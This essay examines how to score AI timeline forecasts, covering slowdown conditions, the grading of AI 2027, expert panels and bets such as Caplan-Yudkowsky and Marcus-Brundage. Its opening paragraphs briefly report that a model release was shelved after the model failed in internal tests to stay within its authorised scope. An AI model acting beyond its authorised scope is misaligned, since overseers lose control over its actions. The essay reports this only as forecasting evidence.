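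Some AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

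It isn't clear whether any of this breaks the condition. Shelving a public release needn't slow a company's internal research, and the group's first milestone, an automated coder, concerns what happens inside a company. A training pause is a better candidate, but a two-week pause can't explain why a forecast was off by two years. Somebody could also argue that learning to control a model is part of the technical work, so pausing to fix it isn't a deliberate slowdown. The group's November forecast assumed that nobody slows development "by much", which leaves open how large a slowdown would count.

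One solution is to extend the deadline by the length of the pause. If the leading company pauses the relevant work for two weeks, a deadline of 31 December 2027 moves to 14 January 2028, and the forecast stands. A named judge would have to decide which pauses count, but the forecaster couldn't use a short pause to cancel the whole prediction. This works less well for a partial slowdown, such as a limit on computing power, because the judge would need to estimate how much it had delayed progress.

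The other obvious solution is to score the forecast only if nobody slows AI down. That can penalize an honest forecaster, because people are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AGI is feasible by 2028 and that it isn't. If it is feasible, she expects a 60% chance that governments or companies delay it past the deadline, and if it isn't, nobody will bother. Her chance of AGI by 2028 at the fastest feasible speed is 50%. But the cases without a slowdown consist of

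- feasible and not delayed: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- not feasible: 0.50.

AGI arrives in 0.20/0.70, or about 29%, of the cases that count, so her honest 50% would look far too high even though she had made no mistake. The chance that AGI would arrive if nobody intervened differs from how often it arrives in the cases where nobody intervenes, and a scorer can observe only the second.

To avoid this, a forecaster can publish an unconditional probability beside the conditional one. In the example it is 20%, since AGI arrives only if it is feasible and not delayed. We can score the 20% whatever governments do, and separately score her 30% chance of a slowdown (0.5 × 0.6). If she publishes only the 50%, as in the group's kind of forecast, planners can learn something useful about how fast AI could move, but she can't claim a full hit or accept a full miss unless the condition clearly holds.

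### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

A forecaster may also try to make her own prediction fail. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040, a scenario that proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors want to slow research, force AI laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. If governments follow this advice, superintelligence will arrive later than the group's own forecasts imply, as the group intended.

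If governments act on a warning and the predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, that doesn't show the warning was right. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 50% chance if nobody acts and 10% if governments do, while a sceptic gives it 2% either way. Governments act and no catastrophe follows. The first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 98%, so it favours the sceptic slightly, by about 1.1 to 1. Both will feel vindicated, but the outcome barely helps a neutral reader choose between them.

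A claim that a warning worked needs evidence of how it worked. The claim is stronger if the forecaster named the danger and the remedy in advance, governments then adopted the remedy, and tests found that the danger was real. The behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests is evidence of this kind about one risk, though it does little to show whether a catastrophe was close. Axios noted that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, but such attention alone isn't evidence that the scenario delayed anything.

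AI 2027 largely gave up the excuse that a failed forecast was a successful warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues stated on its front page that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". If 2027 turns out to be quiet, they can hardly say the warning worked unless they can point to something that changed because of it. AI 2040 is partly a recommendation, as Lifland explained to AXRP before its release, so a later reader shouldn't score its favourable events as predictions.

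### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have broad timelines, with probability spread over a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. His first reason was that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would require thinking it very unlikely that equally well-informed opponents see more clearly. His second was that many of these experts already have broad distributions, which people overlook when they quote a single year.

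In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, as his group defines it, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thought a policymaker who heard this forecast described as "4 years" would imagine something between three and five. He noted that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

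Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Even a forecast this wide can score badly. He gave about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. If the AI arrives by then, his log score is ln 0.20 = −1.61, and someone who said 50% gets −0.69. If it doesn't, Ord gets −0.22 and the other person still gets −0.69. An honest forecaster should accept a lower score in one case in exchange for a higher score in the other, as Ord does.

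He also argued that governments should prepare for an early arrival, because they would be least ready for it, and shouldn't use uncertainty as a reason to wait or to pick the date they prefer. But he thought people could still take on projects that need years to have an effect. If a book needs five years, a 20% chance that AI arrives first still leaves it with about 80% of its expected value. One reader agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people should concentrate on early dates, because those scenarios are more dangerous and today's work can influence them more. Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree in this way about where effort does the most good.

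Ord also advised people who take late dates seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI arrives late. That advice is sound as long as it changes only how they present a forecast. If they change the probability they publish, they are adjusting it to protect their reputation, like the forecaster who moved from 2032 to 2033.5.

When a reader asked how to explain a distribution to ordinary people, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters "can't rule out" an arrival before 2030 and consider one before 2040 likely. He intended this partly for policymakers, who can't wait for the near-certainty that scientists usually want. This wording is much better than a single year because it gives an early and a late date equal prominence. But "can't rule out" fits a chance of 2% as well as one of 40%, so no outcome could prove the 2030 claim wrong.

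Another reader proposed giving three numbers, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th, much as American universities do for admitted students' test scores. The first reader doubted that most of his friends would follow three numbers. Policymakers probably could, and Ord's essay contains a version that suits them well. He divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. Adding these up gives a sentence that a minister can repeat and a scorer can check: "One leading forecaster puts the chance at 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037." Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so anyone who repeats the sentence should also say when he gave those numbers.

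## Testing long forecasts by their short-term predictions

Nobody can fairly score even the first of Kokotajlo's three probabilities before January 2029. Until then, readers can judge how far to trust a long forecast by checking its interim predictions, the short-term claims that follow from it. Greenblatt's checkpoints for Anthropic were interim predictions, and several groups have since graded many more.

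### What an interim result can show

An interim result favours one view over another only if the two views implied different probabilities for it. Suppose Ana and Ben make three predictions about next year.

| Prediction | Ana | Ben | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a new programming exam | 90% | 90% | favours neither | favours neither |
| AI companies' revenue doubles | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 for Ana | 2 to 1 for Ben |
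| AI doubles the pace of research at a leading company | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 for Ana | 1.8 to 1 for Ben |

Ana and Ben both expect AI to pass the exam, so a pass wouldn't help us judge which of them is right, even though Ana could truthfully say her prediction came true. The pace of research is a much better test. A reader who initially thought them equally likely to be right should give Ana an 83% chance of being right if AI doubles the pace, and Ben a 64% chance if it doesn't.

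The prediction also has to follow from the long forecast. If Ana would keep her dates whatever happened to the pace of research, the result might show how well she understands AI companies, but it wouldn't test her dates.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026 the team behind AI 2027 graded what the scenario had predicted for 2025. The method, set out in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), was to estimate how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. Each quantity gets a pace multiplier, which is in effect

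pace = months the scenario took to reach a level / months the world took to reach it.

A pace of 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach it until October, so two or three months of the scenario took about six in reality. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders put the pace for valuation at 0.44.

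| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | two versions of the curve | between them or level | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
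| AI's boost to software research | rising through 2025 | about where the scenario had started | behind |
| Computing power | steep growth | steep growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | mostly level |

The team averaged these categories in several ways and got between 58% and 66%, which it summarized as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The team preferred the category figure because the team is mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, and the choice also made its forecast look less accurate.

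To turn the pace into a date, the team stretched the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. At 65% of the pace,

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029.

With the other averages, the same calculation gives a start date between May 2027 (at 84%) and April 2028 (at 58%). The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

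This step is the weakest part of the exercise. It assumes that the later stages will run late in the same proportion as the earlier ones, but the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development, which had hardly begun in 2025. Someone who expects AI to stall before that point could have agreed with most of the 2025 predictions, so their success is only weak evidence for the scenario over that view. The team seems to have recognised this, since it guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo brought his forecast for an automated coder forward by only one month to take the method into account.

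### Graders with a stake in the result

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have to make many small choices, and outsiders should check whether those choices favor the forecast. The AI 2027 team made some that did and some that didn't. It judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, including one about AI developers' written rules for their models that it admitted was already true at publication. But it also marked itself wrong on the race between companies. AI 2027 gave the leading American company an advantage of three to nine months, and the team now thought it was two months at most. A reader pointed out that the team hadn't said which company was ahead, which makes that grade hard to check.

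Revising a baseline can also make progress look slower than it was. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI's boost to research speed will rise from 1.3 times to 1.5 times over a year, but the forecasters later decide that it was only 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. The boost grew by 0.2, as predicted, but compared with the scenario's starting figure of 1.3, it hasn't grown. Something similar happened with the grade for AI's boost to software research, because the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025. The low grade reflects a real error about the starting point, but it is little evidence about the rate of change since.

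For the coding curve, the question is instead which prediction to grade. The team reported both 0.66, from comparing reality with the graph it published in 2025, which contained an error, and 1.04, from comparing reality with a central run of the model behind the graph. Readers in 2025 saw only the graph, so an outside grader should probably use 0.66 for the forecast and keep 1.04 as evidence about the model.

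By July 2026 the team had added a note that the pace was more like 75%. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. AI did advance quickly in those months, and the grader on Second Thoughts thought that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario. But the team had also changed its list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where it had not been slow. This was reasonable because their deadlines had passed, but without a result for the old list as well, a reader can't tell how much of the rise from 65% came from progress in AI and how much from the new list.

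The largest miss in August was public concern about AI, which had barely risen in the survey the team had chosen as its measure. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to be a much bigger topic than a year earlier. One reader trusted the survey more than that impression, because forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that others should give the survey more weight than his impressions. He also suggested that public concern shouldn't have counted towards the pace, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. He is probably right, but the argument would have been more convincing if he had made it before the miss.

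Some of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 will be harder to meet. On a central run of the 2025 model, AI should by then have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure in May was about three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, or about one every six weeks.

### A surprise in November

A more discriminating result came from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its models' scores on well-specified tests were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland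 and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which is about 2 to the power 0.8. They judged that to be five months ahead of AI 2027's forecast.

Few forecasters had expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi thought that people who changed their views a lot after reading the report had been wrong beforehand, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. So the group's worst recent error was to underestimate the speed-up, although its critics accuse it of expecting too much too soon.

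How much the result should count depends on how well METR could measure it. Suppose one model gives a 4% chance to a speed-up this large and another gives it 30%. If we knew that it had happened, the evidence would favour the second model by 7.5 to 1. But suppose METR would publish such an estimate 80% of the time when the speed-up is real and 20% of the time when it is smaller. The chance of seeing the report is then

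first model: 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.22
second model: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38,

and the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. Outsiders can't easily improve on guesses like these, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One of its co-founders agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Mother Jones also reported critics' complaint that METR depends on the company's cooperation.

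Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He used little Anthropic data because, he said, the company had not released any as detailed. METR and Naam may both be right, since they looked at different companies and measured different things.

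### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Whereas the AI 2027 team graded one forecast, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The table shows the results, which Epoch AI published, and the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

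| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
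| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, where some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores for hacking.

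The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the question, which used an old number for OpenAI and so gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, so the correct figure would have raised their forecasts to $19.2 billion at most. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in the year. People who expected AI to transform the world within about fifteen years did not foresee this growth. They also expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did.

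Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had reasoned that AI couldn't invent truly new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but that rating could also rise if AI gave enough help to people with basic training.

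### The missing difference between short and long timelines

Epoch compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the questions about benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference wasn't statistically significant, since a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate (p = 0.39).

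This result doesn't show that short and long timelines are equally well supported. The test could have missed a real difference, and the groups' timelines weren't very far apart. Since 90% of respondents expected the event by 2040, most of the people with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. The sample included few people like Ben, whose median is sixteen years away. The 421 respondents also provide less evidence than 421 independent tests would, because they all forecast the same five benchmarks in the same year.

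Most importantly, people with long timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Those who expected machine intelligence by 2030 did tend to forecast higher scores, but someone can expect the same scores and doubt that they mean much. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that machine intelligence is decades away. They differ mainly over how much people can infer from benchmarks about progress towards machines that can do every job. No benchmark result could settle that, so both of them should have predicted roughly the null result on this question.

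### Forecasts that expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Favours the experts by |
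|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. If they were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65:1, but the real ratio may not be much above the 2:1 to 4:1 from a single row.

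Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Their median forecasts for carbon capture in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual amount was 0.01. The average individual also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Anyone who presents a list of correct interim predictions as evidence of insight should therefore show that extending the trend would have been less accurate.

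The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed anyone's views. One question that is still open could give stronger evidence for one group over the other. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that favours the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

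The institute now surveys a standing panel, which has made the same kind of error. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than the experts' forecast for 2026 implied.

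In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

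The panel's later dates imply a sudden slowdown. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8. The medians therefore imply as much progress in the last eight months of 2026 as in the three or four years after it. Some experts may have a reason to expect this, such as a shortage of computing power. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who assume a doubling every four months or so, would expect it much sooner. These forecasts differ enough to make the date a useful test.

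Errors in the other direction are easy to find, but they come from different people. When jessicata evaluated predictions about 2025, most had overestimated what AI would be able to do. She noted that published predictions are a skewed sample. If careful forecasters lean towards "no change", the panels have the opposite bias. Citing only one of these records can make AI forecasters look uniformly too excited or too cautious.

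### Ranges that are too narrow

Some overconfidence is visible before any outcome is known. The AI researcher Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. When asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, respondents gave such narrow and scattered ranges that at most half could be right, whatever the answer. If respondents had been as reliable as they claimed, about nine in ten ranges would contain the answer.

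Suppose five people are 90% sure that the answer lies between 40% and 60%, and five others are 90% sure that it lies between 80% and 95%. No answer can fall in both ranges, so at least five of the ten will be wrong. Carlini found the same pattern on all his questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad, although any of them could have given a range from 0 to 100. Like reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, this check can be done without knowing the outcome, but it can only show that a group is overconfident, not which of its members are.

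The AI Digest respondents did better. Their 80% ranges, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time, did so 70–87% of the time on the five benchmarks. Giving a range was optional, and fewer than 150 people gave a valid one on each question, so those who did may have been more careful than the rest. They also had to predict only a year ahead and had recent scores to start from. On revenue, where they had less information, their ranges contained the outcome only 58% of the time.

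### Why benchmark accuracy may not carry over

A forecast of transformative AI has to predict both how capable AI will become and what effects those capabilities will have. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 95% chance that AI will reach expert scores on every current benchmark by 2028. Ana thinks such AI would have an 80% chance of transforming the economy within five years, while Ben thinks the chance is 10%. If AI reaches those scores by 2028, Ana and Ben will have predicted it equally well, and their disagreement about the economy will be unchanged.

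Benchmarks also tend to leave out the parts of work that may slow AI down. A test needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and Naam argues that this selects clear-cut problems over messy ones. Epoch makes a similar point about RE-Bench, where tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. An AI that beats human experts on the test might therefore still be unable to replace them. Revenue grew faster than even the enthusiasts predicted, which is evidence against concluding that AI must be less useful than it looks. But revenue can also rise because more people adopt a product that hasn't improved much.

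People have disagreed widely about what even direct measurements of AI's effect on research mean. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would conclude from several hypothetical results. The sample was tiny, but asking beforehand is the right approach, because each side has to say what a result would mean before knowing whether it supports their view.

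### What could separate the views by 2028

By this standard, some popular indicators are nearly useless. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expect many more data centres by 2030, with median forecasts between 83 and 92 gigawatts, so building them won't show who is right. Higher scores on existing benchmarks won't either. It is better to use indicators on which people who expect transformative AI early and people who expect it late already make different predictions.

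| Indicator | Result that would favour early dates | Result that would favour late dates | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up overall progress at a leading company | well above 2 and still rising | stuck near 2, or lower when measured again | companies control the evidence |
| Length of real tasks that AI completes reliably at work | weeks or months | hours or a few days | few companies publish it |
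| An automated coder | by the end of 2027 | not by the end of 2028 | someone has to judge a hypothetical choice |
| Revenue of AI companies | keeps growing several-fold a year | slows sharply | adoption can raise it without better AI |
| Hiring of junior staff at large technology firms | collapses as AI takes over their work | stays near today's 7% of new hires | has many other causes |

The arrival date of the automated coder could even test colleagues' forecasts against each other. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by November 2027 if nobody slowed AI down. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about 16% by November 2027. If the automated coder arrives by then, the result would favour Kokotajlo's August forecast by about 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result would favour Lifland's by about 1.7 to 1.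 Both have since moved to earlier dates, but their August forecasts are on record and can still be scored.

The pace of research looks like the most informative of the five, because a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be unlikely if AI's effect on research speed had stopped growing. METR could repeat its study at Anthropic in 2027 with the same method, and also run it at OpenAI and Google, where Naam's data suggest slower progress. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project already asks the public to predict AI's effect on research speed, alongside benchmarks, revenue and opinion. People who expect a long wait should answer it too, since a survey answered mostly by people who expect AGI by 2040 can't show how accurate the sceptics' predictions would have been.

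## Bets and scoring methods that do not wait for the outcome

A forecaster risks almost nothing by answering a survey. A bet adds a counterparty, agreed terms and a penalty for being wrong. It pays out only after the outcome, but the odds people accept may show what they believe when they bet.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others bet on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the probability of such growth is 20%. Both sides helped define the terms. Moll contributed a clause that measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. MacAskill contributed one that counts only humans in the population, in case official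 statistics ever include AI systems. They also agreed which data release to use if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, but they haven't yet chosen an arbiter for disputes. A bet on economic growth is more closely tied to transformative AI than a bet on a test score would be.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone can't collect on an ordinary bet if they are right. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that outcome, solved this by paying the pessimist first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes their bet, which is still open. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

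In effect, Yudkowsky took out a loan that he needn't repay if the world ends. Doubling the money in 13 years takes a real return of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year.

If Yudkowsky can earn a real return of r on the $100, he gains on average when his probability p of the world ending is above

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, later borrowed on much harsher terms. As *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* explains, the other party gave PauseAI €10,000 in 2024. Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if any of them are still alive. That is a real return of 20% a year over about 3.75 years.

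| Real return the borrower could earn | Break-even chance of doom, Yudkowsky | Break-even chance of doom, Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |

The two bets have the same two-to-one odds, but Colbourn's is much better evidence of what the bettor believes. Yudkowsky could sensibly have accepted his bet while giving doom by 2030 only a 10% chance, if he had a good use for the money. Caplan himself calls that bet primarily one that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. The 40% figure for Colbourn is also uncertain, because the money went to a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, and he may think it does much more good there now than the same sum would in 2028.

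### Bets on what AI can do

Mitchell Kapor made a formal bet with Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed on stakes of $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold long text interviews with the computer and with three people, and the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human.

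The bet is open, and people now argue mostly about whether anyone will enter a suitable machine. In a discussion on the prediction market *AGI When?*, one trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms. Someone could presumably adapt an existing model, but a company has little reason to. One side might also concede without a test. Traders gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in a July 2025 copy of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. Three months later, forecasters on Metaculus gave him 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil has been strict with evidence in his own favour. In 2014 he rejected the claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and said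 he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Yudkowsky's disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has been settled. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and whether an AI built beforehand would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this a chance of under 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it over 16%. They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", which they measured in bits. Taking the probabilities as exactly 8% and 16%, the credit was

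log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold
log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 1/8 of a bit to Christiano if none did.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the human time limits (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Google announced the same result, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

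Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued for months over what would count. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the market's page how he would judge it. He would give no partial credit, allow four and a half hours for each day's problems, and not let a company run a hundred systems and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might have let a company try the problems months after the contest, while Christiano had meant an AI built before it. The gold medals came early enough that this difference didn't matter.

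The result was much less informative about transformative AI. Christiano had written that a gold medal for an AI would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. To be consistent, he should have lowered it to about 24% if no AI won gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved, and Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. With a slightly different set of problems, the bet could have gone the other way. He and Yudkowsky had also chosen the olympiad partly because they couldn't find a clear disagreement on the deeper questions.

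Marcus made his bet about ten AI tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if AI's probability of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so even someone who thought it was 80% should have taken Marcus's side. The pair warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

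Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help. AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of these three. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage have already changed the terms once, narrowing a task about converting mathematical proofs after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns.

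The bet remains open. In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero", but he has a side in the bet and the judges haven't ruled. In January 2025 the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

### Why the odds reveal so little

Even with well-written terms, accepted odds are a poor guide to beliefs about AI, partly because money may be worth less after the event. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to MacAskill's side in a world where the economy has grown by 15% in a year, because everyone will be richer. If p is the chance of such growth, his side now breaks even when

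4 × 0.5 × p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3.

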